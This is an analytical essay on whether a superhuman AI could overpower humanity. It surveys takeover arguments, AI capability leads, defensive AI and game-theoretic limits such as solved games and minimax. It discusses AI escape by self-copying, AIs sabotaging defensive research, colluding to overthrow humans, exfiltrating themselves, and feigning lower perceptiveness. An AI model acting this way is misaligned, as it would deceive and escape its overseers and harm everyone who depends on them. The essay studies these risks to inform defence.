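Suppose a project would take people ten years, half of it spent thinking and half testing. An AI that thought ten thousand times as fast would finish in about five years. If it also needed only a tenth of the tests, it would finish in about six months. Better judgement about which tests to run therefore matters more here than faster thinking. Running tests at the same time would save more time, but it would require more laboratories, materials and staff, which an AI without resources would not have.

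### Would an AI start with nothing?

Hoel's picture of a single drone on a hostile map is the easiest part of his argument to dispute. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *I am Bing, and I am evil* (2023), he himself warned that an escaped AI might first copy itself about a million times. Each copy would need a computer to run on, but together they would not be a lone agent. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* likewise states the usual argument for catastrophe in terms of a set of AI systems, on whatever scale is likely to occur.

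Advanced AI systems in 2026 were not isolated from the world either. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May that leading companies offered widespread access to their models, and that the models anyone could download were at most a few months behind the best. In a statement that Clark reproduces, staff of the major Western AI companies write that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list their August 2026 essay, which reports early evidence against that belief from two case studies. If the companies are right, AI systems will do much of the work inside the organisations that build their successors.

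People can have access to AI without relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in September 2025 that, almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors in one survey said they used AI, but this included tasks like transcribing notes, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. These figures are too old to describe late 2026, but they show why the number of users is a poor guide to how much authority AI has. Hoel's premise depends on the money, accounts and machinery that people let AI control.

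Even a system with no authority might acquire some. Readers of Understanding AI suggested that it could earn money from remote jobs and hire people to act for it, or take over the software that assigns warehouse workers their packing tasks. Lee replied that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers would need factories to build an army, and officials would ask what they were for. Recruits would work out what they were making, and some would report it. Building the factories on a remote island would first require ports and airfields, and governments would notice the deliveries.

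This is a good answer to the robot army scenario, because the AI would face an obstacle even if it had a fortune. It is less reassuring about attacks that need no large factories. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a biological attack would still require materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders several chances to intervene. But a laboratory is easier to hide than an arms industry.

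Lee's answer also assumes that the people in charge would want to stop the AI. A reader of Hoel's essay thought it more likely that humanity would hand over control, letting AI make more and more decisions until people were as helpless without it as they are now without electricity. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) argues that an agent better than humans at planning, persuasion and coordination would gain control of crucial resources and institutions, whether or not it was hostile. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure, but admits that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so.

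Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful, because they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be good business. That gives companies a reason to prevent visible errors, but less reason to worry about a system that works well for years while they grow dependent on it. They also concede that if a person must approve every action, that person tends to start approving without really checking, or the company loses out to a less careful competitor. And they expect people to delegate a great deal to AI. The EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* takes Narayanan to mean that AI will make most of the decisions that Apple's Tim Cook makes now.

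### If the AI starts with substantial resources

The information limit still applies almost in full. An AI that runs a thousand laboratories still has to wait for its experiments, although it no longer has to persuade anyone to perform them. Hoel's point about starting conditions also remains true, but it no longer automatically favours humans. In the formula above, an AI with a hundred times its opponents' q needs only a little over 1% of their resources to be stronger. Lee's argument from detection holds only while someone other than the AI is watching the factories and can close them.

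Much then depends on whether people could take the resources back. Lee observes that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining significant political power. Turning their ideas into bombs and decoded messages took vast resources, which governments supplied and kept control of. An AI with a large budget might similarly be able to spend it only while banks, suppliers and staff kept cooperating.

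However, the comparison with Fermi and Turing is more reassuring than it should be. Both men wanted the Allies to win, and Roosevelt and Churchill did not depend on them to run the banks or report from the front. If an organisation relies on an AI to keep its accounts, manage its suppliers and monitor its other AI systems, its directors may still have the legal right to switch the AI off. But they would need to learn from another source that they should, and the organisation would need to be able to operate without it.

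## The view that defenders with AI of their own can hold

That other source could be a second AI system that the first does not control. Comparisons with chimpanzees, or with a grandmaster facing Stockfish, omit this possibility because the weaker side has only its own brain. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think a second AI system changes who would win, as does Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

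### The adviser and the chief executive

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI far better than today's humans in many fields. But they point out that people will also have powerful AI tools by then, so the system would have to beat a humanity much stronger than today's.

Barak and Edelman sort AI systems by how far ahead their goals reach. A short-term system produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program that passes its tests, or it may drive a car or trade shares. A long-term system pursues aims that take years and involve many other agents, such as maximising a company's value over a decade or taking over the world. Barak and Edelman argue that people would lose control only if powerful long-term systems existed and, in several key fields, were the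 only powerful systems, so that anybody who relied on short-term systems would be at a severe disadvantage. They doubt that the second condition would hold.

Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run and staffed entirely by AI. An AI adviser can explain its recommendations by pointing to something the human can measure, for example that selling a product at a loss will win market share. An AI chief executive might follow a strategy that nobody could summarise, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is an answer to every possible sequence of replies, too many for anyone to follow. The board would have to trust the AI blindly and stick with its plan to see any benefit. Barak and Edelman find little evidence that such strategies work outside games, because the real world is too unpredictable.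 They expect an AI engineer to be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

Chess is an awkward precedent for Barak and Edelman's view. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would now contribute nothing. If business or war turned out to be more like chess than they believe, a leader who insisted on understanding every move would slow the team down. Their best answer is that checking a solution is usually easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, for example, even though it took thousands of years to discover.

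### What the Swedish scores can show

Barak and Edelman also reproduce figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests with their later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
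| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman say that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. They think it implausible that companies paying such salaries would overlook cleverer candidates who could do the job better.

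The table is good evidence that Swedish companies and voters choose leaders largely for qualities other than intelligence, but much weaker evidence about where the benefits of intelligence run out. The army's scale stops at 9, which is only two standard deviations above the mean, so no occupation could have averaged three above it. Chief executives of larger companies also tend to score higher, which would be surprising if extra ability had stopped mattering.

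A rough model shows how little the averages settle. Suppose that the heads of large companies are three standard deviations above average in talent for the job, and that this talent has a correlation of r with the test score. Their average score should then be 3r standard deviations above the mean. The actual figure is 0.85, so

r = 0.85 / 3 ≈ 0.28

Test scores would then account for only about 8% of the differences in talent between Swedish men. But if the relationship continued in a straight line, a machine twenty standard deviations above the human mean in the tested ability would be between five and six standard deviations above the mean in talent for running a company, which is probably better than anyone in Sweden. Barak and Edelman believe the line flattens out. They may be right, but a table of human averages cannot show what happens so far beyond the human range.

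### Buterin's reply to "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin replied in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) republished the reply with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

Buterin sets aside whether AI will improve so quickly. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers but leaves everyone else's defences roughly where they are, even though it also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

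Buterin roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut disease transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make an eighteenfold reduction. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others, so the full reduction would be just about enough to stop even measles from spreading. Buterin's range for the total reduction is tenfold to twentyfold, and tenfold would not be enough to stop measles.

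He wants each person to have a loyal AI that is only slightly less capable than the one trying to manipulate them. He expects software makers to guard against hacking by using AI to find dangerous flaws before they release a program. He does not promise that humanity would win cleanly, but a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world from attacking.

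All this requires that Consensus-1 does not already run the world's police and armies, cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and has not persuaded people that they don't need any. Buterin therefore thinks it is dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope it is benevolent, because people would have no means of resisting it if it were not.

Kokotajlo agreed that a single dominant AI would be dangerous, and conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. He still expected humanity to lose. He wrote that even if France protected its power grid from a superintelligent hacker, it would also have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies.

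The case that defenders with their own AI can hold out therefore depends on how far that AI lags behind the attacker's, how soon they use it, and whether it is really on their side.

### How long a lead has to be

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a lead of months could be decisive. He thought a country thirty years ahead of the rest in technology could probably have conquered the world during or after the industrial revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

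He later found a mistake in this argument. As he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he had confused the number of ideas that only the leader possesses with the time a rival would need to catch up. Suppose progress becomes g times faster. The lead needed for conquest falls to

30/g years

If the two projects get nearly all their new ideas from a common pool, the gap in ideas hardly changes, but the rival can now close it g times faster. A lead that began at L years therefore falls to

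L/g years

The leader still needs L to be at least thirty, so faster progress has not helped. But if each project depends on its own discoveries, a lead of one year would be enough once progress was thirty times faster. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. They stay three seconds apart as they accelerate, but the distance between them grows.

Much therefore depends on what share of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He expected such a company, perhaps already controlled by its own AI systems, to take over the government through lobbying, activism and some skulduggery rather than by fighting the American army.

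Buterin made a related point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. If all AI systems grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Even with exponential growth, what a lead is worth depends on the pace. If capability doubles every d months, a system that is m months ahead is stronger by a factor of

2^(m/d)

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable.

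In his comments on Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead would probably be too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had a trustworthy AI, but he thought that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because installing physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. This is a good point about robot armies, which have to be built, but it is less reassuring about an attack carried out entirely in software.

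### How far behind defenders would be

The AI that defenders can most reliably get is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best of them on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models that companies offer to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. The research group Epoch AI, which uses its own index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

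The gap in cybersecurity may be wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For one model, the American government's testers found a narrower gap in cyber than in general ability. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from the previous December in general ability but one from February in cyber.

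The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model would cope with a new attack.

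Defenders can also pay for closed models, and no single company was far ahead in building them. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to the front than it had been since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is fairly close to Kokotajlo's wish for several companies within three months of one another. But he was thinking of a period when AI is rapidly improving itself, and rivals may find it harder to keep up under those conditions.

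All these comparisons leave out models that companies keep private. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Governments may also want to hold models back. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that the Trump administration was still debating how best to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of concerns about safety and national security. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but also from most defenders. If the hostile AI were an unreleased model, those defenders would be behind by the public gap plus the time its developer had kept it private.

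### From having AI to using it

Defenders who have a good model may still act too late. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, and users were exposed only because the fixes took time to reach them.

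Yudkowsky has raised a broader doubt about the hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI. Some people had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of it. The example is small, but it counts against the assumption that people will build a defence simply because AI makes it possible.

Some defences also do little good until nearly everyone has them. Suppose Buterin's measures cut transmission eighteenfold wherever people use them, and that they cover a share a of all the encounters in which a disease could spread. If each case would otherwise infect R₀ people, it now infects

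R = R₀(1 − a + a/18)

An outbreak dies out only if R, the average number of people each case infects, is below 1. For a disease as contagious as measles, with an R₀ of 15, covering 90% of encounters still leaves each case infecting more than two people, and stopping the disease requires covering almost 99%. With an R₀ of 3, about 71% is enough. An attacker who could design the disease would presumably aim for the more contagious kind.

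Buterin admits that some of his measures look unrealistic on a short timetable. He is more optimistic about defences against persuasion, since only a limited number of politicians, officials and programmers would need them at first, and many of those he has met already consult several AI systems before making a decision.

### Whether the defenders' AI is on their side

The most serious objection is that the defenders' AI may not be loyal to them. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that, in the scenario Buterin was criticising, all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, and people would depend on those systems to invent the defences. If air filters or immune boosters threatened the coalition's plans, it could produce poor versions or none at all.

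Davidson thought that people could catch this. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a list independently. A good idea that appeared only on the human list would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could then train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such evidence. He said that outside experts could list many things OpenAI should do to avoid gathering unaccountable power, and that OpenAI would be doing few of them, but that people cannot agree on whether this makes the company sinister or just different from what they would like. Davidson's test is still worth running, but it can reveal only the omissions that human experts can notice.

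Having many developers helps if their systems fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each has a 30% chance of producing a trustworthy AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

Demski worries that even hundreds of companies would train their systems by similar methods on similar data. If all five systems turned out well or badly together, the chance would be only 30%.

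Several untrustworthy AI systems might be useful to people if the systems did not trust one another. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, expected them to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and then divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not instead make a deal with humans and inform on the rest. Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, whereas an AI planning a coup has given its partners good reason to doubt its promises. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but did not expect them to work reliably, partly because people would be unlikely to offer a large enough share of future resources. He also thought that once AIs became capable enough, people would be unable to judge which one was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as proof that a system had tried to copy itself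 out of the company's computers. Informers would therefore be most useful against plots that leave such evidence, and a sufficiently capable AI would have good reason to avoid those plots.

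## Games in which extra skill brings no gain, or a loss

Defenders would have less need of a loyal AI, or of one as capable as the attacker's, in a contest that the attacker cannot win by playing better, such as noughts and crosses. Game theory explains which games are like this and what the weaker player must know and do to benefit. It also describes a few games in which the more perceptive player does worse.

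### Working backwards from the end

Suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The second player can always win by taking two counters when the first takes one, and one when the first takes two. Each round then removes exactly three counters, so the second player takes the last one. The same strategy works whenever the number of counters at the start is a multiple of three. A second player who follows it will beat any opponent, including a superintelligence.

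This method, called backward induction, starts from the final positions, whose results the rules fix, and works back towards the beginning. It applies to any finite game between two players with opposed interests if the game involves no chance and both players can see the full position. A position with White to move is a win for White if at least one move leads to a win for White, a win for Black if every move leads to a win for Black, and otherwise a draw. The same rule, with the colours exchanged, covers positions with Black to move. Working back to the starting position shows that either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw.

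Game theorists usually credit this result to Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) explains that he did not use backward induction and was more interested in how long a player in a winning position would need to win. He claimed that it would never take more moves than there are positions in the game. Dénes Kőnig found a gap in the proof, and László Kalmár soon filled it and clearly stated the three possible outcomes.

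Zermelo's theorem does not give the result of perfect play for a particular game, or a strategy for achieving it. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, the first player can always win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. Researchers call a game like this ultra-weakly solved. They call a game weakly solved once they also have a strategy that secures the result from the start, and strongly solved once they know the result of perfect play from every position.

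Connect Four is strongly solved. Players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows and try to get four in a row. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) describes how a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory tabulated the whole game in 47 hours. The first player can force a win by starting in the centre, and the best defence delays defeat until the 41st disc, when only one space is left.

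Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that draughts is a draw when both sides play perfectly, using a computation they had begun in 1989. They first worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until they reached positions whose results they knew. The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, about one for every five million of the game's roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

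The search could be so small because a player who wants to avoid losing needs only one good answer to each move the opponent might make. If every position offers ten moves, there are 10¹⁰ ways to play the next ten moves, but a strategy for one side has to cover only 10⁵ of them because it fixes that side's own five moves.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Takizawa's program looks up the correct move while more than 36 squares are empty, calculates later moves, and never loses. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that a miniature version of chess is a draw too, with a proof short enough for a person to check in full.

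These strategies are much harder to find than to use. Schaeffer's team had more than 200 processors running at once in 1992, but anyone with the finished program can now hold a draw at draughts against any opponent, including one that nobody has built yet. A defender can therefore rely on a strategy that someone much cleverer found, if there is a way to check that it is sound.

### Why chess is probably a draw

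Chess is unsolved, but there is strong evidence that it is a draw with perfect play. Wilhelm Steinitz, who became the first world champion in 1886, wrote that all experts already thought so. The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in his title match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. Modern players make fewer mistakes, so fewer games have a winner.

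The change is clearer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may consult computers. According to results listed by CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 26% of games were draws in the first world championship final, played from 1950 to 1953, compared with 93% in the thirtieth, from 2017 to 2019. The share fell to 87.5% in the 2020 to 2022 final, but one competitor lost 13 of his 16 games, and at least 116 of the 120 games among the other players were draws. Edwards, who won that final with only two more wins than losses, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that strong events now regularly finish without a single win.

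Chess programs show the same pattern. According to *HERT book is drawish*, a discussion on a computer chess forum, Stockfish 11 drew 71% of 500 games against itself from a set of fairly balanced openings, and the later Stockfish 16.1 drew 94% from the same set. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* (Uski, November 2025) reports 100-game matches between two newer versions from the normal starting position. With a minute each plus 0.6 seconds a move, 98% of the games were draws. With twice as much time, all of them were.

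Chess has not become less drawish, although the leading computer tournament now produces more wins. Its organisers choose lopsided openings, and each program plays both sides of them, because the matches would otherwise produce too few wins to separate the best programs. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat a newcomer called Reckless with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses in the Top Chess Engine Championship final that ended in April 2026. The finals that Stockfish won in 2019 each had 81 draws in 100 games. The forum user Modern Times, in *COMPLETED*, ran 728 games among 14 programs from lopsided openings. White won 303, Black won one, and 58% were draws, compared with about 93% in a similar tournament with ordinary openings.

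If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, better players should draw more often, and they do. Uski declared chess solved, but other forum members objected that the evidence was not a proof. Two versions of the same program may miss the same winning line, so a game could end in a draw even though a win was available. Correspondence players use several programs and do their own research, so their results reduce this concern but do not remove it.

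A drawn game also limits how far ahead of a good player even a perfect one can be. If a player scores an average of s per game against a perfect opponent, the rating gap implied by the Elo formula is

D = 400 × log₁₀((1 − s)/s)

A player who draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the rest scores 0.45 per game, which puts it only 35 Elo points behind. At 98% draws, the gap is 7 points. The perfect player can do no better than this against that opponent, however intelligent it is.

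The history of chess ratings is weaker evidence of such a limit. In a 2018 blog post, Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, noted that computers' ratings had risen roughly linearly for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, and suggested that designing better machines might show similar diminishing returns. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the two players' expected scores by ten, so a linear rise in ratings means that this ratio grows exponentially against a fixed opponent. The growing share of draws between programs is better evidence that they are running out of room to improve.

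Those draws do not help an unaided human, because even if a drawing strategy for chess exists, people cannot play it from memory.

### Secret choices and the minimax theorem

Backward induction does not work directly when players choose at the same time or keep something hidden. In matching pennies, two players each secretly lay down a coin. The first wins a penny if both coins show the same side, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player can guess the first player's choice, the first will always lose, so it seems that the better psychologist should win.

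The first player can escape by tossing the coin. Let p be the chance that the first player shows heads and q the chance that the second does. The first player's average winnings per round are

u = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If p is one half, the first bracket is zero, so u is zero whatever q is. Even an opponent who has studied the tosser's whole life and thinks a million times faster will only break even on average.

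John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a similar result holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided the players can randomise. His minimax theorem says that each such game has a value. The first player can guarantee winning at least that much on average, and the second can guarantee losing no more than that on average. A strategy that secures a player's guarantee is called a minimax strategy. In matching pennies the value is zero, so each player can guarantee breaking even on average by randomising. Without randomising, neither can guarantee losing less than one penny.

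Tossing the coin is safe, but it wins nothing on average from an opponent who always shows heads. Showing heads 60% of the time would win an average of 0.2 pence a round from that opponent, but an opponent who noticed could switch to tails and win the same amount. That possible loss is the strategy's exploitability. In matching pennies it is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of showing heads, and it is zero only for a fair toss.

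Real games can be too large for anyone to find an exact minimax strategy, but an approximate one may be good enough. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), Bowling and colleagues describe one for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They had a program play against itself and gradually shift towards the choices that would have done better in earlier hands. A perfect opponent would gain on average less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand against the resulting strategy.

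To show how little that is, they imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years, or about 61 million hands. Over that many hands, a perfect opponent would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, but luck would typically move the total by about 40,000 in either direction. Even after a lifetime of play, the perfect opponent probably could not show with the usual 95% confidence that the strategy had any weakness.

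The guarantee is only as good as the value of the game. Suppose a museum has ten doors and one guard, who catches a burglar only by choosing the same door. If the guard picks a door at random every night, a burglar gets in 90% of the time, however intelligent the burglar is. To lower that rate, the museum needs more guards or fewer doors.

A minimax strategy also requires a source of randomness that the opponent cannot read or influence. People usually fall into patterns when they try to invent random sequences, so they should use a coin or a computer instead and keep the result secret. The theorem covers only games between two sides. In a game with three players, a strategy that is safe against either opponent alone may lose if the two work together.

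### Holding the draw

A draw in theory becomes a draw in practice only if the weaker player makes no losing mistake. Suppose each move carries a chance e of a slip that the opponent will punish, and that slips are independent. The chance of surviving n moves is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

A defender who has to be right every day for years needs to be almost perfect, because even a small chance of error adds up. If one slip loses the game, a player with a 1% chance of slipping on each move has a 67% chance of surviving 40 moves, and a less than 2% chance of surviving ten such games. Reducing slips to one in a thousand moves raises those chances to 96% and 67%.

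Even very good human players make mistakes. Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues describe as the greatest draughts player who ever lived, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, but a program that never makes mistakes would have lost none.

Intelligence can matter again here, because many moves may keep the draw in theory but differ in how hard they make the game for the opponent. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program for an old board game that is also a draw with perfect play. An ordinary perfect player treats all drawn positions as equal, but this program chooses those in which the opponent will have trouble finding the moves that keep the draw. In one group of such positions, its opponents almost always made a mistake and lost.

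In the formula, such a program raises e. If it raises the defender's error rate from 1% to 5% of moves, the chance of surviving 40 moves drops from 67% to 13%. The defender is sure of the theoretical result only when e is zero, so a defender who can still err has reason to fear a cleverer opponent even in a game that is theoretically drawn.

Defenders can get e close to zero by letting a computer follow a proven strategy, but mistakes can also come from outside the strategy. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) mentions a game in which the program Leela had a safe position but lost on time, probably because of a bug. Edwards says one of his wins in the world correspondence final came from a clerical error. Both losses counted, even though they had little to do with chess.

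### Keeping the game closed

All these results assume a closed game, in which nobody can change the rules or act outside them. A player who cannot win at draughts might bribe the opponent, cut the power to the opponent's computer or tamper with its table of safe moves. The draughts proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to that contest.

The effect is easy to state in a zero-sum game. Let X be the strategies that the rules allow the attacker, and X′ a larger set that also includes bribery and sabotage. Because a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller,

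max over x in X′ of min over y of u(x, y) ≥ max over x in X of min over y of u(x, y)

Extra options for the attacker can therefore improve the game value for the attacker or leave it unchanged, but never worsen it. The defender can gain from new options too, such as a spare power supply. Once both sides can act outside the original game's rules, that game's value is a poor guide to who will win.

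Tournament chess stays closed because arbiters enforce the rules and both players have reasons to obey them. A war or a coup has no arbiter with power over both sides. Some parts of such a conflict can still be nearly closed, for instance when an attacker can reach a machine only by sending it messages of a fixed kind. But this helps the defender only if the attacker has no easier way to achieve the same goal.

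This is why noughts and crosses is a poor model of a struggle for power, although it refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent player can win any contest. MIRI answers that real life offers far more kinds of move than a board game, which amounts to saying that real life is not a closed game. Part of the defenders' task is then to close it before the contest begins, by removing options that the attacker needs.

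### Being readable

The minimax theorem covers only zero-sum games. For games in which both sides can gain, Ismail argues that no AI could be superhuman in every respect. By his definition, a superhuman AI outperforms a representative human in at least one game, that human never outperforms it in any game, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average. His argument assumes that the human can read the AI's code and so knows its strategy, that the AI cannot predict the human's strategy, and that the human chooses whatever earns the most against the AI's strategy.

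His proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue while the total prize grows. In one simple version, the player who stops at decision t gets t + 1 points and the other gets t − 1. If nobody stops in a game of m decisions, where m is even, the first player gets m + 2 and the second gets m. At the last decision, stopping earns the second player one point more than continuing, so the second player should stop. Expecting this, the first player should stop one decision earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier decision, so the first player should stop immediately, taking 2 points and leaving the other with nothing.

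In experiments with long games like this, people hardly ever stop at once, and they earn much more by continuing. An AI that stopped immediately would do worse than the average person, so it would not be superhuman by Ismail's definition. A superhuman AI must therefore continue at least some of the time. A human who knows from its code when it will stop can stop just before it does and finish two points ahead.

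There seems to be a gap in the proof, because it considers the AI's chance of stopping only at the first decision. Take the version above with 100 decisions, and let the AI move first. It continues until decision 51, stops there with a probability of 70%, and otherwise never stops. A human who reads this plan would get 51 points by stopping just before. Waiting is better, because it gives a 30% chance of reaching the last decision and taking 101 points, and the average is

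0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 101 = 65.3

The AI averages 0.7 × 52 + 0.3 × 99 = 66.1, slightly more than the human. A similar plan works when the human moves first. An AI can therefore reveal its strategy without falling behind, if it leaves part of the strategy to chance.

The three assumptions are also demanding. Ismail accepts that an AI might be superhuman if any of them failed, for example if it could predict the human's choices by modelling the human's brain. Someone who reads the code of a large AI system does not necessarily know what it will do, and working out the best reply could take as much intelligence as the system has. Finishing two points ahead also would not stop the AI from doing harm in some other game. The argument is more useful as a reminder that a player who can predict an opponent has an advantage that does not depend on being more intelligent.

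### Foresight as a handicap

Being able to predict an opponent's choice can also leave a player worse off. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight. The table ranks each driver's results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The first number in each cell is for the driver who can foresee the other's choice.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
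|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeing driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Foreseeing driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The other driver can exploit this foresight if he knows about it. If he swerves, the foreseeing driver will go straight, leaving him with 2. If he goes straight, the foreseeing driver will swerve, since 2 is better than the 1 from a crash. He therefore goes straight and gets 4, while the foreseeing driver gets only 2 despite predicting correctly and choosing the best reply.

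The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) counts 78 different games in which two players have two choices each and can rank all four results without ties. The paradox arises in six of them, including Chicken. In two others, the ordinary player can do better than the omniscient one but cannot get his own best result. Foresight is therefore a handicap in about a tenth of these games. Such situations may be more or less common in real life, and Brams thought that Chicken was not the best model of the Cuban missile crisis.

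The paradox arises only if the other driver knows about the foresight. If he did not know, he might swerve out of caution, and the foreseeing driver would go straight and get 4. A very perceptive AI would therefore have a reason to appear less perceptive than it is.

Brams thought that different rules could also remove the omniscient player's disadvantage. If the players can take turns changing their choices after the first result, and both look ahead to where the changes will lead, they can settle on swerving together, which gives each a payoff of 3. Jordan (2023) replies in *Game theory and omniscience* that the omniscient player cannot escape the disadvantage in the ordinary version of the game. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because drivers who can change their choices are playing a different game from drivers who must choose once. Brams warns in *Superior Beings* that such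 results are guides for thinking, with no empirical evidence behind them.

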